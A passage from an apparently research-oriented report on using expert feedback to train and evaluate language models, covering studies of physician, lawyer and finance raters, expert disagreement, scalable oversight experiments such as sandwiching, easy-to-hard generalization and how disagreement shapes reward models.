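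Participants could not tell whether a doctor or the model had written an answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and 50% to 53% for the model's. They also found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That cautious wording would not warn a lay reader that this was the wrong operation.

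The model is very old, and current ones make far fewer such errors. The doctors' answers were also hasty forum posts, some with typos, so presentation probably counted against them. But raters for preference tuning also see only the text, so they face the same difficulty.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in law. GPT-4o and specialist lawyers answered 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Fifty people who did not know the source of each answer rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9. GPT-4o's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second group of 78 people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers told people the source.

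Nobody graded these answers for correctness, so the ratings don't show how many errors the public missed. Two of the answers give a better idea of what a lawyer adds, because in both the lawyer questioned something in the user's account that GPT-4o had accepted. One user was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited two planning statutes and advised the user to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that rules about colour or material apply only in special cases, such as a conservation area or a listed building. Another user quoted a section of a "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o explained the offence as though a law of that name existed, while the lawyer worked out which Act the user probably meant.

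### Where experts look

Raters with medical training can miss errors in a long answer. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and divided them into short sections. The first raters included medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. GPT-5 then searched the same answers for factual errors. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, and in nearly all of them the raters had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

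The experts found errors in 703 of those sections. GPT-5 had flagged about 75% of the 703, while a typical first rater had flagged about 17%. Almost half of the sections were in the sample only because GPT-5 had flagged them, which favours GPT-5. The reviewers also had reason to expect errors, so they may have been too ready to find them. When two of them reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but this was barely more than would be expected by chance, because they said "error" so often.

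Even so, GPT-5 missed about a quarter of the errors that the experts confirmed, including some that people had caught. The study suggests having a model and several readers list suspicious passages, then having an expert rule on each one. An expert who reads a long, mostly correct answer from start to finish can overlook a wrong phrase as easily as anyone else.

Experts and judge models also grade differently. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was given the reference answers, graded answers to open exam questions. Agreement between the experts and the model was 0.65, measured by kappa. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or changed the meaning. The model relied more on whether an answer used the same words as the reference, and often failed to catch replies that did not fit the question's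 context.

Expertise seems to matter less when the instructions already contain it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models sorted texts into categories. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Agreement among the non-experts was similarly high on the first group of texts, and they divided in much the same way as the experts on the second. If the experts had seen something that others could not, they should have kept agreeing with one another on the texts that divided the models.

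### Models that write better answers than physicians

In the cases so far, the expert has known more than the rater. The scarcity view is harder to defend when the model answers better than the expert.

OpenAI designed and ran a test, published in June 2026, that compared its own product with physicians. It asked physicians to reply to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free model in ChatGPT, above the physicians and the older models on every criterion, including accuracy, completeness and usefulness for a health decision. The panel also found that the model's replies less often missed a warning sign, failed to ask for needed context or overlooked local healthcare conditions.

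An earlier test measured whether physicians could at least improve a model's answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with a rubric that physicians wrote and a judge model, GPT-4.1, applies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that physicians raised the scores when they edited answers from the models of September 2024, and that physicians working without a model scored lowest. By April 2025, the newest models, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored so well that physicians could no longer improve on their answers.

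Two limitations weaken these results a little. OpenAI itself noted that doctors do not normally write chat replies, so the test suits the models better than the doctors. A long reply can also meet more rubric criteria than a short one just by mentioning more things.

HealthBench Professional, a later test built around questions from clinicians, deals with the second problem. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases with individual rubrics and a score that takes length into account. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1. About a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for the models'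 weaknesses, which probably made the test harder for the models than ordinary questions would.

Researchers outside OpenAI have found much the same. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), a study of care after patients leave hospital, physicians rated answers from all four AI set-ups above those of other physicians, without knowing the source. Most of the advantage was in completeness. The accuracy gap was smaller. The study's own system averaged 2.45 and the physicians 2.28, and several AI answers were less accurate than the physician's answer to the same question. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a diagnostic system gave the right first diagnosis more often than each of eight primary care physicians, by 7 to 47 percentage points, but each physician saw only about 30 cases.

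Written cases leave out much of what a doctor notices in person. The Decoder reports that in simulated video visits, primary care physicians did better than Google's AI co-clinician in all seven areas tested, with the largest lead in spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations. That advantage may not last. In August 2026, Palepu and Schaekermann reported in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that another Google system performed at an expert level in a randomized study of simulated video consultations.

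### Writing, correcting and judging

Experts can write an answer, correct one or judge one, and these tasks have not lost value at the same rate.

Of the kinds of feedback experts give, writing example answers has lost the most value. If a panel of physicians prefers a model's reply to one that another physician wrote with no time limit, training the model to imitate that physician will probably make its ordinary replies worse. Expert-written answers are still useful where the model lacks a fact or was never trained on how practitioners handle a certain kind of case, but this requires only a small number of well-chosen answers, far fewer than developers once paid people to write.

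Correcting kept its value somewhat longer, at least on average scores. But an average can hide the corrections that matter most. A physician might edit 1,000 replies, each scored from 0 to 1, fixing one dangerous reply so that its score rises from 0 to 1 but making the others slightly less thorough, lowering each of their scores by 0.01. The total would fall by about 9 points, so the editing would look harmful even though it removed the only reply likely to hurt anyone. The published comparisons mostly report averages and can't rule this out.

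In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that AI working alone will probably do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, also includes an objection from John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, that some of the cited studies were only simulations and others contradicted the paper's conclusion. Emanuel answered that the paper was predicting the situation four years ahead. Both the paper and Whyte's reply are about patient care, so they don't settle whether physicians' corrections are still worth having as training data.

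Expert judging has held up best, and the results against physicians' writing depend on it. Physicians sat on OpenAI's panel and wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so the models won by physicians' standards. Expert judgment is therefore necessary for measuring a model, but this doesn't show that a developer needs large amounts of it for training. Good presentation can also sway experts. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians, too, rated the model's answers higher when they did not know the source, and the physicians in the post-discharge study rewarded completeness more than accuracy. An expert's general preference may therefore have some of the same faults as a layperson's. A ruling on one specific claim, like those Cecil and Freedman collected, uses more of what the expert knows.

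### Supervising a model that knows more

If expert judgment is mainly needed as a check, perhaps non-experts could do most of the everyday supervision. Researchers test this with an experiment called sandwiching, so named because the model sits between people who know less than it does about a task and experts who can tell whether it has done the task well. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated the idea two years earlier.

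*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the procedure, which can be illustrated with the earlier question about warfarin and ibuprofen. Non-experts with no training in pharmacy try to get reliable answers from a model that can identify the danger but does not reliably mention it. They cannot ask a pharmacist, but they might have the model criticise its own reply, ask it the same thing in several ways or train it on the replies that still seem correct after questioning. When they think they have succeeded, pharmacists examine the result and compare it with a model that pharmacists supervised carefully. If the result falls short, the researchers change the technique and the non-experts start again.

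Success is measured by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. A small gap would support the transfer view, because a developer could test a method with experts once and then rely on cheaper raters. But the experiment still requires experts who can recognise a bad answer, and the health comparisons suggest that this is getting harder.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software. A non-expert user wants a program but can't fully describe it or check the finished code, and the model has to turn the user's wishes into a detailed requirements document. The aim is to get such a user results close to an expert supervisor's.

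A more formal approach limits how much a non-expert has to take on trust. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's claim only after it passes a series of checks. If a check lets a false claim through at most 20% of the time, and the person carries out the check wrongly at most 10% of the time, a false claim has at most a 30% chance of surviving one round and at most a 2.7% chance of surviving three independent rounds. In pharmacy, however, someone has to design checks that a patient can carry out and then measure both error rates, and that person would probably be a pharmacist.

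Specialists can also help with questions beyond their own specialty. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the fact that experts now specialize narrowly. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient whose illness involves several organs, but may be certain that it is not heart failure. The paper uses such "not this one" labels both to estimate a model's accuracy and to train it. Each label carries less information than a right answer, since ruling out one of four options only raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. But developers can collect these labels on questions that no single expert could answer.

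### From easy questions to hard ones

Another way to save expert time is to train on questions that ordinary raters can answer and hope that the model improves on the difficult ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training questions a model gets from easy ones:

share recovered = (score after easy questions - score with no training)/(score after hard questions - score with no training)

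Suppose a model scores 50% on a test of hard, college-level questions with no training, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high school questions. Training on the easy questions then achieves 80% of the gain from training on the hard ones.

Hase and colleagues tested models on school and college science, arithmetic problems and general knowledge, and defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. With Llama 2 70B, training on easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gain, even when the training consisted of only about ten examples in the prompt. The researchers think the examples brought out knowledge the model already had, which is also the argument for the transfer view.

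Labeling easy questions can even be a better use of money than labeling hard ones. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label, spending a fixed budget on easy questions gave better results on hard tests more often than not. In one set of science questions, easy data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since the researchers cite evidence that people who have a PhD or are studying for one can get up to 40% of specialized physics problems wrong.

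Training on easier questions helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gain, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. But in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models that learned only from easy chess puzzles did poorly on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked more closely at what counts as hard. They used the results of thousands of language models on six test sets to estimate the difficulty of each question, with a formula from educational testing:

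P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

The formula linking a model's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer has the same form as the one linking reward scores to raters' choices. A model whose ability is 1 above a question's difficulty has about a 73% chance of answering it correctly. The researchers sorted the questions in each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains carried over best to neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

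School grade, question length and experts' difficulty ratings were also mostly poor predictors of which questions were hard for the models. A developer who pays specialists to label the questions that specialists find hardest may therefore be paying for labels on questions the model can already answer.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, since Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain imitation, and reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which reward models generalized from easy questions to hard ones, even though models trained to answer easy questions did not necessarily do so. This suggests that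 experts' judgments on easier cases may carry over to hard ones better than their written answers do.

Success also depends on what the model learned earlier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with few examples, with wrong labels and with rewards the model produced itself. Models did well if pretraining had prepared them for the subject and their written reasoning supported their answers. Other models quickly reached perfect training scores by memorising, but then failed to improve on new questions. Training them first on worked reasoning fixed much of this. In a field with few public examples of such reasoning, practitioners may have to write it, and the comparisons of finished replies would not measure that use of expert writing.

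All the easy-to-hard tests need hard questions with known answers, and they stay within one kind of task. The 2026 study of procedures found that models had more trouble applying a procedure to a problem in a different form than to a harder problem in the same form. Moving from general conversation to professional practice may be closer to a change of form than to an increase in difficulty. For example, asking what else a patient is taking before recommending a painkiller is a different kind of task from solving a school chemistry problem, rather than a harder version of it.

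## How often do experts disagree, and why?

Most of the tests so far treated an expert's verdict as correct. But two experts who read the same answer often disagree, and a model trained on one expert's opinions may learn habits that another would mark down. If the experts in a field share a standard, a handful of them can teach it to a model. Otherwise, a developer needs many more experts or has to decide whose standard to follow.

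### Physicians grading the same replies

OpenAI's HealthBench provides a large set of repeated judgments. To check the model that scores the test, OpenAI asked physicians to say only whether a given reply met a given criterion, such as seeking context or referring the user to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The disagreement rate was 22.5%.

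That rate is for single yes-or-no questions. If physicians graded a reply on five criteria, and their disagreements on each were independent, they would disagree about at least one criterion in 72% of replies.

The remaining 77.5% agreement also looks better than it is, because physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would both say it on 59% of cases and both say "not met" on another 5%, so chance agreement is about 65%. Treating every case as having two graders, which was true of 94% of them:

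kappa = (0.775 - 0.646)/(1 - 0.646) = 0.36

Physicians grading a chatbot's replies seem to disagree about as much as physicians usually do when they have to exercise judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases. In trials of the American psychiatric manual, agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28, even though the manual lists the criteria.

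### Why the physicians disagreed

Little of the disagreement came from some graders being stricter than others. A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty made little difference either. Disagreement was 20.8% on family medicine questions and 24.1% on emergency medicine questions, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably. Physicians also disagreed about as much when they graded within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

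Missing information mattered more. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the user's message left anything uncertain and whether more information could have resolved it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

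Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee and mentions no other medicines. One physician may picture a healthy 30-year-old and accept a reply that says yes, while another pictures somebody on warfarin and rejects it. A sentence from the user about their other medicines would resolve the disagreement. When the medical evidence is unsettled, physicians can still agree that a good reply should say so, which may be why those cases didn't produce detectably more disagreement.

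Some of this difference may have another cause. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about seeking context, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether a reply asked enough questions. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Neither the length and wording of a case nor a numerical summary of its meaning predicted disputes well enough to be useful, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which cases need a second opinion.

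Physicians agreed most about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad. This is partly arithmetic, since there can't be much disagreement about a reply that nearly everyone passes, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after correcting for this.

Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw a borderline biopsy a second time repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

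### What the 81.8% "residual" contains

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician's identity and 15.8% to the criterion. They treat the residual 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely built into the task.

But the residual also contains real differences between replies, because the analysis had no separate term for the quality of the reply. If every physician says that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, the physicians agree completely, but their verdicts still vary from one reply to the other. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains this variation, so it goes into the residual.

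A rough calculation can separate disagreement from differences between the replies. If verdicts are recorded as 1 or 0, the variance between two graders of the same case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.113. Subtracting the small part that comes from some graders being stricter than others leaves 0.108, which is 60% of the total variance of 0.181. So about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement, and the other 22 or so are differences between replies that physicians could see and agree on. The 81.8% figure considerably overstates disagreement, though disagreement is still the largest part of the variance.

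### The arithmetic of panels

Individual physicians can be usually right even when the kappa between them is only 0.36. Suppose that each case has a true answer and that each expert independently gives it 87% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.87² + 0.13², or 77.4%, of cases, almost exactly the agreement rate in HealthBench.

If this is the right description, a small panel helps a great deal. The majority of three experts is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

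0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 0.95

A panel of five would be right 98% of the time. Panel size matters for testing because a model that always gave the true answer would be marked wrong 13% of the time if one expert supplied the answer key, and 5% of the time if three did.

A panel of three experts also doesn't need all three to judge every case, because the third vote changes nothing when the first two agree. A developer can ask for the third judgment only when the first two differ. With a disagreement rate of 22.5%, this takes an average of 2.2 judgments per case instead of three.

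However, the gain depends on experts making different mistakes. Suppose instead that all experts give the same wrong answer in 10% of cases, and that each errs independently in about 3% of the rest. Each expert is still right 87% of the time. Two of them now agree on 94% of cases, but the majority of three is right on only 90%, so the panel is less useful even though its members agree more often. Something like this could happen if physicians all tend to favour the more complete of two replies, even when it is less accurate.

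If there is no true answer, a panel can only find the more common opinion. When 60% of a profession favours one treatment, the majority of a three-person panel will favour the other about 35% of the time. A larger panel would pick the more common view more reliably, but wouldn't make it more correct.

### When is there a true answer?

Lawyers agree closely when a court has already decided the question. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned Korean court judgments into lists of issues, each with the court's conclusion. In a life insurance dispute, for example, one issue was whether a death had an external cause, such as choking, or resulted from an existing illness. Seven licensed lawyers, working in two separate groups, read language models' analyses of 44 cases. For each of 300 issues, they marked whether the analysis raised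 the issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion.

The two groups' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Alpha is similar to kappa, with the same meaning for 0 and 1, but it also works for rating scales and larger groups of raters. By comparison, the annotators who checked LegalRewardBench had a kappa of about 0.68, if we assume that they would agree half the time by chance.

Lee and colleagues deliberately left out cases that depend on a judge's discretion, such as those about shares of negligence or compensation for pain and suffering. The lawyers also compared each analysis with a known ruling. Their agreement shows that lawyers can make this comparison reliably, but it doesn't show that they would have decided the cases the same way.

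In finance, *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025) found almost no agreement among five expert annotators. They rated answers to questions about the annual reports of seven large American technology companies, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Alpha ranged from -0.07 to 0.13.

Even for factual accuracy, alpha never rose much above 0.10. Experts can check a statement against the company's report, but they still have to judge whether an answer with one small error deserves a 3 or a 4. Most average ratings were also close to 4, which lowers alpha in the same way that a common verdict lowers kappa. Few answers were clearly bad, so the experts had few clear differences in quality to agree on. Mohsin sensibly chose not to treat any one annotator's score as the truth.

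In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had graders assess much more complicated work: whole financial models in spreadsheets, of the kind bankers use to price a takeover. The rubrics had up to 140 scoring criteria and described what earned each score. In the rubric for one type of model, a spreadsheet earned 50 points for sources if every reference came from a permitted source and named the financial period, but only 20 if one reference was imprecisely labelled. The graders' scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with a lead expert's.

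Correlation doesn't measure how often graders agree, since two graders' scores would correlate perfectly but never match if one always gave ten points more than the other. The people who graded the AI-made spreadsheets were trained data annotators, not experienced modellers, and a finance analyst guided them and checked their scorecards. The two finance studies therefore differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap between them to the rubric. But Krumdick and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the rubric was the main thing that changed. They had a judge model grade with and without it, and the model's correlation with the human grades was 0.20 without the rubric and 0.63 with it.

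Experts can agree on a broad verdict and still score the same answers differently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators all agreed that every question and model solution in a sample of business cases was usable. But when they scored the same answers, only 46.7% of their pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

Comparing two items avoids some of the problems with rating scales, because experts don't have to decide what a 4 means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts judged the same paintings by choosing between pairs and by rating them from 1 to 5. Their agreement with the group was 0.79 for pairs and 0.69 for ratings, and the gap was usually larger for more subjective qualities.

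### Chemists and a truth nobody can see

In chemistry, a question often has a true answer that the person judging can't see. For example, whether a new compound will act on its target is a matter of fact, but a chemist looking at a drawing of the molecule has to estimate it.

In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), four medicinal chemists tried to identify which compound in each of 12 pairs an AI agent had proposed. The other was a similar compound that the researchers had held back. No chemist did reliably better than chance, though 12 pairs were too few to reliably detect a modest ability to spot the AI's work. In another set of questions, the chemists chose the best candidate for a stated goal and showed no preference for either the AI's proposals or the held-back compounds.

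This result measures skill at one task, not agreement between chemists. Four chemists could each be right on half of the pairs whether they gave identical answers or often disagreed. Even agreement on which compound looked better wouldn't show that the compound worked better.

Published kappas also often measure agreement between an expert and a model, which is easy to mistake for agreement between experts. *Beyond SMILES* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.22 between experts and a judge model that scored 80 answers about drug discovery, though 74 of the 80 pairs of scores were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 3. The usual disagreement was over whether an answer was only correct (a 2) or at an expert's level (a 3). *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for choosing the best of three attempts at a financial task, also between experts and a judge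 model.

### Experts' criteria and experts' scores

Although clear criteria may help experts agree, Lin, Hirota and colleagues reported in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (May 2026) that giving a model experts' written standards usually made it less aligned with those experts.

Nine experts scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were language technology researchers and six came from the IT industry. Each expert later filled in a questionnaire about their background and the criteria they used, and explained their scores for some example proposals. The study's researchers then tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the same scores as each expert.

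One of their methods was model editing, which changes a small part of a model's internal numbers to insert particular information. They used it with a few examples and varied how much of the questionnaire they included. Another was fine-tuning, which trained the model more broadly on the expert's past scores. Averaged over the nine experts, the results were:

| Method | Scores that exactly matched the expert's |
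|---|---|
| No information about the expert | 16.1% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and reasoning | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33.3% |

Adding the stated criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. It left the match unchanged for one expert and raised it by two points for another.

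Lin and colleagues think that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though none had changed by more than one point. These results could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how much experts' views change.

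The poor result may also be due to the model, which was small and old, and the editing method, which was designed for inserting facts. A stronger model given the criteria in its prompt might have used them better.

The result is consistent with the success of detailed rubrics in finance and law. In those studies, graders scored the work by following a rubric written beforehand, whereas Lin and colleagues used criteria to predict scores that experts had already given in their own way. A rubric can produce agreement without capturing everything an expert would notice. For example, graders who count correctly labelled sources will agree even if an experienced banker would have rejected the spreadsheet for an absurd growth forecast.

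This supports the scarcity view. If experts can't write down all of their standards, a developer can't collect those standards once and then do without the experts. But the experts may not have had a common standard to collect. The editing worked best on qualities that a reader can judge from the proposal itself, such as technical validity, where about 36% of scores matched. Only 4% matched on innovativeness. Judging a proposal's novelty depends on what else the reader has seen, which will differ among nine experts.

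### What disagreement does to a reward model

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent two groups of experts who want different things. Suppose 60% of pharmacists prefer a short reply that sends the patient to a clinic, and 40% prefer a longer one that explains the risk. With enough judgments, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the short reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap accurately predicts how likely a pharmacist is to choose each reply.

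Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write the replies that experts are predicted to prefer. With the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of writing the short reply by exp(gap/penalty weight). If the model starts by writing each kind of reply half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The model then writes the short reply 98% of the time, although only 60% of the pharmacists preferred it.

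The result can also depend on which experts the developer happened to hire. If hospital pharmacists favour the short reply and community pharmacists the long one, hiring more community pharmacists could change the split from 60-40 to 40-60, and training would then push the model just as strongly towards long replies.

Random mistakes are less harmful. If every pharmacist would prefer the same reply after careful thought, but 13% of their choices are mistakes, the gap in scores is ln(0.87/0.13), or 1.9. The better reply still scores higher, and the developer mainly needs more judgments to be sure of it. But carelessness and a real difference of opinion can produce the same data. A 60-40 split might come from two schools of thought or from tired pharmacists choosing almost at random. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help tell the two apart, since people with a firm view should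 mostly repeat it.

### Clearer cases and better instructions

When experts disagree because facts are missing, the developer can supply them. In the HealthBench cases with uncertainty labels, the overall disagreement rate was about 19%. If adding the missing facts lowered the rate in unclear cases to the rate in clear ones, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, which would remove roughly three in ten disagreements without hiring another physician. That is probably the most that adding facts could achieve, since it assumes that missing facts caused the whole difference between unclear and clear cases.

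However, a model trained only on complete cases gets no practice in asking for details that real users leave out, such as what else a patient is taking. A developer could instead keep the incomplete cases and tell the graders how a reply should handle the missing information, for example by asking about other medicines before recommending a painkiller.

Writing such instructions well takes several attempts. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, domain experts revised a draft guideline. Two annotators then labelled a trial set independently, reviewed their disagreements, improved the guideline and repeated the trial until their agreement was steady. On the main data, kappa was 0.75 for the logic of the advice and 0.71 for its realism. Two people who had not helped write the guideline then labelled 30 examples and reached 0.90 and 0.78. This is reassuring, because the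 first two annotators may have agreed partly because they had discussed the guideline at length, not because its text was clear.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, uses a similar procedure to raise agreement among experts without taking much more of their time. Agreement matters because the company checks its judge models against the experts' labels. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the company's report on its own family of models, describes the procedure in an appendix on working with experts.

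Chen and colleagues cite a review that found that 77% of published guidelines for human evaluation had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, including ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and no instructions for unusual cases. At Thomson Reuters, the work starts with a language model drafting the guideline. A person then revises it against the list of flaws, and a model checks it again. The company uses a person for the revision partly because it doesn't trust a model to detect ethical oversights or unconscious bias.

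Experts next try the guideline on a calibration batch, which the organisers fill with varied and awkward cases because almost any guideline looks clear on easy ones. The experts label the cases independently before discussing them. If they talked first, the more senior or confident person might settle the matter, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the guideline is clear.

After the full round of labelling, the experts review only selected items again. If two of them can't agree, the question goes to a neutral expert, so that it isn't "settled by whoever argues longer". Chen and colleagues say the workflow has been effective in practice, and they recommend it for any field that uses expert labels to check a judge model.

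### Settling disagreements or keeping them

In adjudication, a further expert decides disputed cases. This suits questions with a true answer, such as whether a cited statute is still in force, because the adjudicator can look it up. On a question of professional taste, the adjudicator's decision is only one more opinion, but it becomes the final label. Adjudication also leaves one label per item, so the finished data look unanimous. *ShiJianBench* therefore reports its kappas from before adjudication, since agreement figures calculated afterwards can overstate how much the experts agreed.

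Panels and adjudication are usually better value for test data than for training data. Every wrong label in a test counts against models that gave the right answer. In training, random mistakes tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, so a developer who can afford 3,000 judgments may do better with one judgment on each of 3,000 pairs than with three on each of 1,000. This doesn't hold if the experts share a bias, because more judgments of the same kind will only reinforce it.

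When experts have good reasons to disagree, the developer can keep the range of their opinions. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this for tests, because it helps developers tell a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Lin and colleagues go further and suggest that a model should represent several expert views and show where they differ, instead of imitating one "correct" expert.

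Developers can also train a reward model on the split in expert opinion. If three of five pharmacists prefer reply A, the developer can train the reward model to predict a 60% preference for A, instead of using a majority vote to record A as simply the better reply. The gap between the two replies' scores then stays near 0.41, reflecting the close vote. Reinforcement learning can still favour A almost every time, as in the earlier example, unless the developer also limits how strongly it optimises for small differences in score.

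Recording the range of expert opinion requires more than two judgments per item, though. Exactly two physicians judged each item in 94% of the HealthBench cases, so the data can show that they disagreed but not whether the profession is evenly divided or one of the two held an unusual view.

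## Which form of expert feedback works best?

An expert can choose between two answers, write a rubric, write a reference answer or correct what the model wrote. Comparisons are the quickest and can rank answers well, but they don't record why the expert preferred one answer. Rubrics and corrections include more of the expert's reasoning in the training data, though a model can learn to score well on a rubric while its answers get worse.

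### Four ways to spend an hour

In the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released, one question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But the initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him.

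A doctor could turn that knowledge into feedback in four ways:

| Form | What the doctor provides | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A choice between two answers | One training pair |
| Rubric | Weighted criteria, such as "recommends about 150 mEq" | A way to score any later answer to this question |
| Reference answer | A full answer | A standard for grading, or an example to imitate |
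| Edit | 780 changed to 150, with the reason added | A pair that differs only where the model was wrong |

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work and 4.73 minutes to score one against an existing rubric, or about 31 comparisons or 13 scores an hour. Writing an answer takes far longer than grading one. In FrontierFinance, the test of financial spreadsheets by Krumdick and colleagues, professionals needed an average of 18.3 hours to build a spreadsheet, while grading took just over 2.5 hours per task.

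Marking up an answer may take little more time than reading it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. Each disliked passage produced another training pair, so the average item yielded 10.4 pairs instead of one. That is about 82 pairs an hour instead of nine, but an hour's pairs come from only eight items, and the annotators weren't specialists.

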